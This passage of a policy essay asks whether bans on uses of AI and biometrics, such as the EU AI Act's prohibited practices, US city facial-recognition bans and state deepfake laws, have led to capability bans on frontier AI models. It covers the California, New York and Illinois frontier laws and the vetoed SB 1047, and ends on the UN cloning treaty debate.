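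The existing ban is already hard to enforce. When it took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, found that about one in six women in the European Parliament appeared in sexual deepfakes online or had their names attached to such material. They blame mostly small sites, often based outside Europe, and want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" pages that lead to nudifiers.

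Small firms also face much smaller fines. They pay at most €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is *lower* (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudifier company with a turnover of €1 million would owe no more than €70,000.

A capability ban would have an advantage in enforcement because few companies can train a frontier model, and regulators know who they are. Most of these companies also have large revenues and customers in Europe that they would not want to lose. Authorities would still struggle to measure the forbidden capability.

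### The separate chapter on powerful models

Supporters of a capability ban may do better with the AI Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models, where capability matters from the start. SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the definition of systemic risk, which is a risk specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". The model must also have a significant effect on the EU market, because so many people use it or because it could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, rights or society on a large scale. Providers of such models must assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

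The Commission alone enforces these rules, through its AI Office (Orrick, 2024). It can demand documents and evaluate a model, and independent experts may carry out the evaluation on its behalf (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission may request that the provider reduce the risk. The article also lets the Commission request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

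Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses such a request. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is less than half the maximum for a prohibited practice.

The Commission's power to take a model off the European market comes closer to a capability ban than anything in Article 5. The Commission could use it because of what a model is able to do, even if the provider had a good purpose for the model and nobody had misused it. Parliament and the Council would not have to pass a new law. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026 and does not appear to have withdrawn a model yet.

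However, the power applies to one model at a time. A developer would learn whether a capability is forbidden only after an evaluation and a negotiation, rather than in advance as under a ban. A later Commission could judge the same capability differently. The decision would also be open to political pressure, since the Commission would be removing a named company's product, very likely an American one, at a time of trade tension with the United States. A recall would do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

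The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office a larger role in policing prohibited practices. When a company builds a chatbot on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office, rather than a national authority, now usually supervises the chatbot too. The Commission also supervises AI systems embedded in the largest online platforms, such as Grok in X. So the officials who evaluate what a frontier model can do may also decide whether a chatbot built on it breaks Article 5. The AI Office started with capabilities and moved on to uses, which is the opposite of what we would expect if use bans helped to create capability regulators.

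The chapter on general-purpose models is probably the likelier route to taking a dangerous model off the market, because it already provides the power to do so. To create a standing ban, lawmakers could add a clause to the chapter that forbids providers to release a model above a stated level of capability without adequate safeguards. They could borrow the safeguard test from Article 5(1a) and use the AI Office's evaluations to decide which models the ban covers. The Commission must evaluate the AI Office's powers by August 2028 and review the whole Act by August 2029, and it could propose the clause on either occasion. Judging by the Grok affair, the change could come sooner if a scandal breaks while lawmakers are already considering a bill.

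A ban on training would be harder to fit into either part of the Act. The EU passed the 2026 regulation under Article 114 of its treaty, which allows it to harmonise national laws so that the single market works. That basis suits rules about what companies may sell, but a developer that trained a model for its own use and never offered it to anyone in Europe could argue that the training had nothing to do with the single market.

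## What became of city bans on facial recognition?

American cities began to ban police use of facial recognition in 2019, five years before the EU passed the AI Act, so we can now see how the police, the companies and later city councils responded.

San Francisco passed the first of these bans. Its supervisors voted 8 to 1 on 14 May 2019 to stop the police and other city departments from using facial recognition, according to KQED's *San Francisco Bans Police, Municipal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). Oakland, Berkeley and the Boston suburbs of Somerville and Brookline passed bans the same year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why some cities and states ban facial recognition technology*. Catherine Crump, who runs a technology law clinic at Berkeley, told the ABA Journal that she had never seen communities put a moratorium on a surveillance technology. Communities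 normally argue about a new police tool and then adopt it with promises of oversight.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had already published a model law in 2016 that campaigners could ask councils to copy. It gave councils control over the surveillance tools their police buy, and a council could add a ban on facial recognition to it. In 2020, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests followed. Campaigners there dropped a broader reform agenda to concentrate on facial recognition, and the city council unanimously banned police use of it in February 2021.

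Bans on facial recognition spread quickly among cities with similar politics and then stopped spreading. Vice called Minneapolis the 16th city to pass one. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* gives a slightly higher count, with roughly 18 cities by the end of 2020, five more in 2021 and none in 2022 or 2023, for a total of about 23. New Orleans later repealed its ban, so about 22 remain if no other city has added or dropped one. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies, so roughly one in 800 works under a city ban.

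### What the ordinances forbid

San Francisco made it unlawful for any city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition or any information obtained from it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny*, 2019). The rule covered all 53 departments but exempted the airport and the port (Burt, *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*, 2019). The ban did not apply to businesses or residents, and the police could still use footage from private cameras.

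A city council that bans facial recognition is mostly giving orders to its own staff, so it doesn't have to inspect companies or win lawsuits against them. A firm in that city could still develop face-matching software and sell it to police in the next county.

Even so, the ordinance covered more than the supervisors intended. It made the iPhones that city employees carried illegal, because the phones unlock by recognising the owner's face. The supervisors had to amend the ordinance before the end of the year. A ban on a broad AI capability will need very careful drafting to avoid the same mistake.

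Portland, Oregon, went further in September 2020 by also barring private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels. Of the city bans, this comes closest to binding the private sector as a capability ban would, but it did not restrict the technology itself. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) describes a developer building a tool to identify police officers at protests. He checked and learned that Portland's ban did not prohibit his work, because it was a private use.

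### Who had something to lose

Most of the early bans changed very little for the police. San Francisco's police department had stopped testing the technology in 2017, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco*. Police in Springfield, Massachusetts, had no plans to use it when councillors moved to block it.

Detroit's police, by contrast, had used facial recognition since 2017, under a contract signed without public input or council approval. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) describes the campaign against the technology. In September 2020 the activist Tawana Petty told the council that "predominately white cities" were banning a racially biased technology that Detroit was using on its Black residents. The council renewed the contract. Campaigners also won an ordinance that requires community input on surveillance purchases,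 but Petty objected that the policy let the police define the "exigent circumstances" in which they could avoid seeking that input.

Wrongful arrests, which advocates often give as the reason for the bans, can explain at most the later ones. The press reported the first known cases in 2020, and the bans of 2019 owed more to studies showing higher error rates on darker faces. By the end of 2020 there were at least three such cases, all of Black men, and Detroit's police had made two of the arrests. Detroit kept the technology even though it had the best evidence of harm. Whether a city's police already relied on the technology seems to have mattered more than such evidence.

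Opposition from industry was also weaker than usual in 2020. Technology companies had recently lobbied hard against bans, but New America's *With Congress Passing on Police Surveillance Bills* (2020) describes how their tone changed during the protests. IBM told Congress that it would no longer offer or develop facial recognition, voluntarily giving up a capability and not just a use. But other companies kept selling the technology, so police departments could still buy it.

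New Orleans banned facial recognition while its police were using it, and the ban lasted about nineteen months. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition* reports that the council voted in December 2020, a month after a local news site revealed that officers had used the tool despite years of denials. By the earlier reasoning from Bayes' rule, this ban was stronger evidence than San Francisco's because it took away something the police wanted.

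### Reversals

According to *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Dave, 2022), homicide reports in New Orleans were 67% higher over the two years to 2022 than over the two years before. The police chief said that officers needed technology to solve the crimes. In July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to let police request facial recognition searches in violent crime cases (Police Magazine, 2022). Two weeks later it added some safeguards. The draft had required a judge's approval for each request, but the council removed that requirement after judges objected that they did not understand the technology well enough (The Lens, *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition*, 2022).

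Virginia reversed itself even faster. Its ban on use by local police took effect in July 2021 and ended a year later. Police there may now use software that scores at least 98% in a federal accuracy test, with little variation between demographic groups. They may not use it for live surveillance or treat a match as sufficient grounds for a warrant. Developers had little chance to comment on the ban before it passed, and they came back the next year with lobbyists and a bill. Lashrecse Aird, the legislator behind the ban, told Dave that the companies wanted a model for defeating bans across the country. A surprise win can give campaigners momentum, as Volokh describes, but it can also prompt their opponents to organize.

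Virginia's accuracy test also shows why ARTICLE 19 told campaigners not to rely on the argument that facial recognition is inaccurate. Once federal testing showed better results, legislators could answer that objection by requiring a minimum accuracy score. Campaigners for capability bans are less vulnerable to this because their case gets stronger as models improve, although the case for using the models gets stronger too.

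In 2019 California banned facial recognition on police body cameras, but state senators added an expiry date. A later attempt to make the ban permanent failed (CPO Magazine), and it lapsed at the end of 2022. Phil Ting, a Democratic assemblyman who had co-sponsored the ban, then promoted a bill to permit some police use, while his former ally, the ACLU, backed a ban until 2034 (Biometric Update). An expiry date makes a ban easier to pass, but its supporters have to win again to keep it. This matters for proposals to pause superintelligence for a fixed period.

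Vermont, which had an almost complete ban on police use of facial recognition, made an exception in 2021 for investigations of child sex crimes. That makes three states that weakened their limits within about two years, while most of the city bans seem to have survived. Police unions, companies and rural voters have more influence in state legislatures than in cities like Berkeley. A ban on frontier AI capabilities would have to pass a state or national legislature, where the record of limits on facial recognition is worse than in cities.

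Research on crime has given opponents of the bans another argument. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, Kim and Joo (2025) found that clearance rates, the share of crimes that police solve, fell significantly after full bans, by about the same amount across racial and gender groups. It is hard to know how much of this the bans caused. Many of them passed in 2020 and 2021, when protests, the pandemic and a rise in violent crime were putting pressure on police. A ban can also hardly have reduced arrests in a city that wasn't using the software.

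*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) uses differences in when cities adopted facial recognition to estimate its effects, with data from 268 cities between 1997 and 2020. Rates of homicide and felony violence fell in cities that adopted it, relative to the others, and racial disparities in arrests for violence did not increase. This evidence is suggestive at best, because cities that buy facial recognition may also be improving their policing in other ways. But a council that wants to repeal a ban can cite both findings, and advocates of the ban then have to argue that privacy matters more than a possible reduction in violence.

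### Asking someone else to run the search

Police can get round a ban that is still in force by asking another agency to run the search. Officers in San Francisco and Austin got round their cities' restrictions this way, with help from neighbouring or partner agencies, according to The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025), which cites the Washington Post. The Markup (2021) found that some police in Massachusetts cities with bans thought they could still use matches from outside their departments. An ACLU lawyer countered that Northampton's law forbids its police to spend any resources on facial recognition, including staff time.

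The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, advises cities to close this loophole by banning information derived from the technology as well as the technology itself. San Francisco's ordinance already banned both, but enforcement still depended on finding out what officers had asked their colleagues to do.

In New Orleans, Project NOLA, a non-profit run by the former police officer Bryan Lagarde, collects video from about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars and churches. In 2022 he added live facial recognition, which about 200 of the cameras now have. These cameras scan for roughly 250 people on the group's "hot lists", according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). Officers received the alerts on an app and made dozens of arrests. The city's 2022 rules allowed limited searches but not live tracking, and were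 written on the assumption that the police would do the searching.

The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025. Councillors drafted an ordinance to widen police use of facial recognition, but postponed it several times, and one of its sponsors withdrew it that August (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025). The pause may have had little effect. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), an ACLU analysis, cites emails in which officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects in November 2025. When a privacy researcher complained, the department replied that these requests did not count as a "use" of facial recognition.

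Vendors have also found a way around the bans. A tool called Track follows people by their body size, hair, clothes and accessories, so most laws on biometric data don't cover it. Computing thresholds for frontier models can become outdated in the same way.

All these workarounds depend on the technology being legal somewhere nearby. Supporters of capability bans can fairly argue that banning the building of a system would remove the supply, while banning one customer from using it does not. But a country that banned frontier training on its own would be in San Francisco's position, because the banned tool would still be available from a neighbour.

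### Up to Congress, or sideways to other tools

Advocates see the city bans as proof that local campaigns can win quickly, and they have a point. In less than three years, local coalitions won about 23 bans without help from Congress, and most have outlasted the crime wave that followed. A national measure was supposed to come next. Democrats in Congress first proposed a federal moratorium in 2020, but six years later none has become law. Mills (2026), in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*, reports that they tried again on 25 September 2026 with a bill that would stop federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and tie some grants to matching bans by the states.

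Minnesota state legislators introduced a bill against facial recognition in February 2026, five years after Minneapolis passed its ban. Townhall (2026) links the bill to the case of Kylese Perryman, a 21-year-old who spent days in jail over a false match despite solid alibis. Evasion and wrongful arrests have given legislators reasons to extend the bans, as the theory of enforcement frustration predicts, but so far few have done so.

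The bans are clearly easy to avoid, as sceptics say, but their claim that the bans are fragile fits Virginia and New Orleans better than it fits the other places. Still, attitudes have changed even in San Francisco, where the bans began. *How SF Went From Restricting Police Surveillance to Expanding It* (Sturm, 2026) describes the shift, and in July the city's supervisors were due to consider a bill that would reduce oversight of surveillance technology (Bultman, *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF*, 2026). A ban can also fail to pass when police would lose nothing they now use. In September 2026 a Maui council committee postponed a bill on facial recognition, which the local police do not yet use (Maui Now, *Maui Council panel advances license plate reader bill*, 2026).

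The bans have spread more successfully to similar uses. New Orleans' 2020 ordinance also banned predictive policing. In October 2026 a San Diego council committee voted to end the city's use of automated licence plate readers (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR*), and the full council voted against the cameras in November (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*). San Francisco kept its readers under tighter rules. In New York the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which campaigns against facial recognition, welcomed a city ban on surveillance pricing, where sellers use personal data to set what each customer pays. These measures all concern what someone does with data about people, and none limits how capable an AI system may be.

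A city would find it hard to go further and ban frontier AI capabilities. San Francisco is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, so a capability ban there would hit one of its main industries. In 2019 its supervisors only had to restrict facial recognition, which the city's police said they had stopped testing.

A few national politicians have worked on both kinds of ban. In August 2019, three months after San Francisco's vote, Sanders promised to ban police facial recognition as part of his presidential campaign. Seven years later, he wrote the superintelligence bill with Casar. Senator Ed Markey, a sponsor of the federal moratorium, proposed a law in 2023 to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own, and another to study whether AI could help people make biological weapons. This is some evidence that use bans and frontier bans attract the same allies. It is weaker evidence that use bans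 led to frontier bans, since both men were already willing to restrict powerful companies and the security services, and Sanders bases his case for the bill on AI companies' promises rather than on the city bans.

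## Did US state laws on deepfakes and biometrics lead to laws on frontier models?

State legislatures are in a better position than city councils to regulate AI developers, and three have now passed laws on frontier models. Most states already had rules on the use of deepfakes or biometric data. If such rules make frontier laws easier to pass, states that have them should be more likely than other states to pass one.

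### Faces, fingerprints and fakes

Illinois passed the first important state law on biometrics, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, in 2008. Private companies there need people's written consent to collect their fingerprints or face scans, and may not sell the data at all. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case over software that recognised faces in users' photographs. Texas passed a similar law in 2009 and Washington in 2017, but both left enforcement to the state attorney general. These laws are milder than a ban because they mostly require consent, and none limits the capabilities of face-matching software.

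Deepfake laws followed in 2019, first in California, Texas and Virginia, as Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo (2025) found in *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States*. By January 2026, 46 states had laws on sexually explicit deepfakes, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present*. Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* reports that only five states had a law on election deepfakes before 2024. By July 2026, 31 had passed one, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*.

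Most of the election laws let a campaign publish a fabricated video of its opponent as long as it labels the video, so they are not bans. MultiState lists only Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas as forbidding deceptive fakes even with a label, and Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) leaves out Oregon. Courts have permanently blocked the California and Hawaii laws for violating the constitutional right to free speech, leaving 29 in effect.

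Congress has passed one law on the subject, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty (Biometric Update, *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes*). Unlike the EU's new prohibition, the Act does not restrict the sale of software that makes the images.

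Texas has come closest to the EU's list of prohibited practices. Since January 2026, its government bodies may not use AI for social scoring, and nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the aim of encouraging suicide, violence or crime. The state has to prove intent, so the second rule is not a capability ban even though it covers development. A chatbot that could talk a vulnerable person into self-harm is lawful under this rule if its developer did not intend that.

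### Three frontier laws

California passed its law on frontier models, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois in July 2026 with SB 315. Both later laws use California's computing threshold for a frontier model, and all three put the heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

The laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. They have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and has set up an office, funded by the developers, to enforce its law (New York State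 Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

None of these laws bans a capability. The closest is a California provision that requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a company commits in its framework not to release a model above some level of skill at making weapons, the state can fine the company for releasing one. But the company chooses the level and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

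The table below shows the overlap between states with frontier laws and states with election deepfake laws in mid-2026. It counts California and Hawaii as having deepfake laws because their legislatures passed them.

| | Frontier law | No frontier law |
|---|---|---|
| **Election deepfake law** | California, New York | 29 states, including Texas, Washington and Minnesota |
| **No election deepfake law** | Illinois | 18 states, including Connecticut, Virginia and Ohio |

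Two of the 31 states with an election deepfake law (6%) have a law on frontier models, compared with one of the 19 other states (5%). If we picked three states at random, at least two would have an election deepfake law about 68% of the time, so the overlap is no more than we would expect from chance.

Illinois may yet pass an election deepfake law. Public Citizen's *Tracker* shows that legislators there added a deepfake provision to a larger elections bill in May 2026. But they passed SB 315, the state's frontier model bill, in the same month, so the provision came too late to have helped it pass. Connecticut also fits poorly with the argument that deepfake laws set a precedent for frontier laws. Its election deepfake bills failed in 2024, 2025 and 2026, yet this year it protected employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping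 AI Law* (2026) notes that the state used the same thresholds as California and New York but did not require safety frameworks.

The other laws on AI uses give the argument little support. Almost every state has a law on sexual deepfakes, so there is about a 77% chance that three states picked at random would all have one. Of the three states with early biometric laws, only Illinois has a law on frontier models, which it passed 18 years after its biometric law. Of the five states that had election deepfake laws before 2024, only California has since passed a law on frontier models.

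There are only three frontier laws to study, so this test could easily miss a small effect, but it is evidence against a strong one. Texas has a biometric law, one of the first deepfake laws and a ban on social scoring, but no frontier law.

### What the three states have in common

Party control fits the pattern better. In mid-2026 Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in 16 states, and all three frontier laws come from that group. Three states picked at random would have only about a 3% chance of all being in it. That figure overstates the evidence, because a search through enough features of any three states will find one they share. Party control is at least a plausible explanation, given the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws.

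Laws on AI uses have won support from both parties much more easily than laws on frontier models. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 14 new laws on companion chatbots and similar products, eight from states under full Republican control and six from states under full Democratic control. Legislators in Tennessee, Utah and Nebraska also introduced frontier bills this year, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, but when Brennen wrote in July, only Illinois was about to enact one.

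Members of both parties voted for the frontier laws that passed. California's Senate approved an early version of SB 53 37 to 0, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* classifies the Illinois bill as "broadly bipartisan". Party control may therefore have more effect on whether a bill gets a hearing than on how members vote on it.

The presence of AI companies only partly explains which states pass frontier laws. California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, by its governor's count, which gives its legislators both expert advice and powerful opponents. Washington, where Microsoft and Amazon are based, has biometric and deepfake laws but no frontier law. Illinois has a frontier law even though no leading frontier developer is based there. Market size may matter more than local industry, because a developer can't easily give up its customers in California, New York or Illinois. However, Texas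 and Florida are also large markets, and neither has a frontier law.

Individual legislators mattered in California. State senator Scott Wiener wrote a frontier-model bill, SB 1047, in 2024. After the governor vetoed it, Wiener introduced a much less strict bill, SB 53, the next year. Illinois offers better evidence that earlier AI laws helped lead to frontier-model laws. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the frontier-model bill SB 315 in the state Senate, had earlier sponsored a law against unauthorised AI copies of people's voices and likenesses. Her experience with that law may have helped her pass SB 315, although she may have sponsored both simply because she was interested in AI.

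Each frontier law seems to have been influenced most by the one before it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two. According to IAPP, a Massachusetts bill also reproduces the text of California's law. Frontier laws therefore serve well as precedents for one another, in the sense that legislators can copy their text.

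Illinois already had a famous use law, its 2008 biometric law, but legislators modeled their frontier AI law, SB 315, on California's approach instead. The biometric law's main strength and most distinctive feature is that ordinary people can sue under it. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 315, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Legislators also reserved AI regulation to the state, which may stop Illinois cities from starting with local bans as San Francisco did.

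### What supporters of the frontier laws cited

If the use laws had made frontier laws easier to pass, we might expect supporters to mention them. The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) discuss the benefits of AI and the danger that it could help people create biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, but they do not cite any law on the use of AI. The summary at the front of the bill mentions deepfakes only because an existing law required a state official to study them.

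*SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists three inspirations for the bill: SB 1047, the EU AI Act and a report by a state working group. It discusses the EU Act's computing threshold for powerful models, but not its list of prohibited practices. The section on existing law covers state agencies and whistleblowers and does not mention biometrics or deepfakes. This omission is only weak evidence that biometric and deepfake laws did not influence the bill, because such sections usually cover only the laws that a bill would affect.

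The same analysis does list harms from deepfakes, including pornography, cloned voices in scams and attempts to influence elections, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. A legislator who had already voted to restrict deepfakes may have found it easier to believe that AI could cause other kinds of harm. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out nearly all of the deepfake examples, because a single incident would rarely do enough harm to count.

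Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Senate, preferred a comparison with product safety. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* quotes him asking whether anyone would let carmakers sell a car with no brakes. Like Wiener, he argued from the danger of the product, which is closer to the reasoning behind a capability ban than anything in the deepfake laws.

Opponents of the RAISE Act discussed precedent more readily. In a 2025 letter published by the R Street Institute, *Multi association letter RAISE Act*, industry associations warned that the bill would set a precedent that could chill innovation across the country. They feared that one frontier law would lead to others, and that is roughly what happened.

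The list of SB 53's supporters is stronger evidence for the precedent argument. Encode Justice, one of the bill's three sponsoring groups, began in 2020 as a student campaign against a California ballot measure that would have used algorithms to help decide who stays in jail before trial. Other supporters included Oakland Privacy, which worked on that city's surveillance rules, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose founder, Marc Rotenberg, co-wrote the essay on red lines that compared AI bans to the ban on lawn darts. Groups that focus on extreme risks, such as the Future of Life Institute, also supported the bill. Some people who had campaigned about uses of AI therefore later supported a frontier law, although SB 53 contains no bans.

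But people who supported one kind of law often did not support the other. Elon Musk cautiously backed SB 1047, while his company X Corp. sued to block a Californian law on election deepfakes. Senator Ted Cruz, the lead sponsor of the Take It Down Act, is among the best-known opponents of AI regulation in Congress.

### The release ban in SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a conditional capability ban, in August 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model, or using it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

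Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

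Suppose a developer's tests showed that a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Under the bill, the developer would have had to take reasonable care to add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse. It could then have released the model only if the remaining risk was reasonable. Otherwise, it could not have used the model inside the company either, even if every intended user was honest. The bill set no fixed limit on capability, so a court might have had to decide what was reasonable.

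California's bill was structured much like the EU's new ban on AI that makes sexual images, but it was stricter in that it covered internal use. It still let developers train the model, so it would not have satisfied people who think training a superintelligence is itself too dangerous.

For a violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, and 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

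### The governor's reasons

Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed it, and Anthropic had given it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, made two main objections to the bill. The first was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. This objection is about capability and, taken alone, would support a wider law. The second was that the bill ignored "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

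The second objection applies the standards of a law on uses to a frontier model. Setting matters a lot for software that reads medical scans or decides who gets a loan, because the same error does more damage in a hospital than in a game. It matters much less for biological weapons. Someone who asks a chatbot how to grow a virus is using one of its most basic functions, answering questions, and may be doing so at home. A law that covered only high-risk settings would not apply there, which would leave out one of the main dangers that Wiener's bill was meant to address.

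Newsom then pointed to the more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI that he had signed in the previous 30 days. The European Audiovisual Observatory counts 17 new laws on generative AI and says that the other legislation mainly concerned deepfakes and digital likenesses. The use laws therefore worked against campaigners in the argument over SB 1047, because they helped the governor reject a frontier bill without seeming to neglect AI.

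This deserves limited weight, because Newsom had other reasons to veto SB 1047, including opposition from some of California's biggest companies, and governors choose which reasons to publish in a veto message. He also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe and might need to act without Congress. Courts later blocked two of the election deepfake laws he had signed that month, so some of the alternatives he preferred to SB 1047 did not last.

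### From a ban to a template

After the veto, Newsom asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two other academic and policy leaders to head a working group on frontier models. The group reported in June 2025 and recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener based SB 53 on these ideas and did not bring back the release ban.

Legislators then weakened even this bill to meet opposition. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic supported the amended bill and welcomed disclosure rules instead of what it called the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s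 world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), his office presented the law as good for both safety and innovation.

New York's legislature also passed a release ban, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Under that version, a large developer could not release a frontier model whose release posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives the threshold for critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

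Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that legislators would amend it afterwards, a practice that gives New York governors a lot of power over the wording. AI companies had urged her to bring the bill closer to California's law, and she opened the negotiations with a text that copied that law, SB 53, almost word for word (City & State New York, 2025). Her text removed the release ban, among other parts (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). The sponsors won some additions, including the new enforcement office, but did not get the ban restored. In 2026 legislators replaced the original text with the agreed one, which also dropped the annual audits (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

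A milder frontier law from another state, California's SB 53, displaced New York's capability ban. Without SB 53, Hochul would have had no enacted American text to offer in the ban's place, although she might well have insisted on removing it anyway. An early, modest law can become the most that later governments will accept.

Illinois legislators started from the Californian and New York laws and added the independent audits that both states had dropped. OpenAI had opposed similar bills before but endorsed this one. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), published by the start-up lobby group Engine, says that OpenAI described the approach as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a national standard. A third such law adds little burden for a company that already has to meet two, which may make it easier to add one new duty at a time. Audits would also give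 outsiders experience of checking what developers do, which a future capability ban would need.

Illinois did not revive the release ban, however, and no other state has passed one. Only the federal government has held back frontier models. The Trump administration has consistently opposed state frontier laws, but Brennen notes that by July 2026 it had restricted or delayed the release of some of the newest models. Its reason was national security, which none of the state laws on deepfakes or biometrics addressed.

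## What do the limits on human cloning and germline editing show?

State AI laws are too recent to show whether limits on a technology last or spread. Governments began to ban human cloning in the 1990s, and campaigners for AI red lines cite those bans as a success.

To clone an animal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg, which holds nearly all its DNA, with the nucleus of a body cell from the donor animal. The egg can then grow into an embryo with almost the same genes as the donor. In reproductive cloning, scientists place the embryo in a womb and a clone is born, as Dolly the sheep was in 1996. Therapeutic cloning, also called research cloning, starts the same way, but scientists destroy the embryo after a few days to take its stem cells. They hope to grow tissue from these cells that a patient's body will not reject.

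Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos. If a doctor uses an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, the child carries the change and can pass it on, which is why scientists call this heritable editing. Ordinary gene therapy alters only a patient's body cells, so the patient's children do not inherit the change.

Someone who wants a cloned or edited child must do laboratory work that also has other purposes, and then implant the embryo. Most bans apply to the implantation.

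### How the cloning treaty failed

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a binding UN treaty against reproductive cloning. Both countries also banned research cloning at home, but they left it out of the proposal because they knew other states disagreed about it. According to *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, a history by the American campaign group Center for Genetics and Society, they believed that a narrow treaty would set a precedent for harder questions about human genetics.

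All the speakers in the first UN talks opposed reproductive cloning, according to UN records from 2002. The United States, Spain and Costa Rica still rejected the narrower Franco-German plan because they wanted to ban the cloning of human embryos for any purpose. Supporters of a total ban argued that a narrow treaty would implicitly authorise scientists to create and destroy embryos. The American delegate, Sichan Siv, added that once laboratories had cloned embryos, it would be "virtually impossible to control what was done with them". Germany's delegate, Christian Much, had warned earlier in the meeting that seeking a total ban and achieving nothing would benefit irresponsible researchers and fraudulent doctors.

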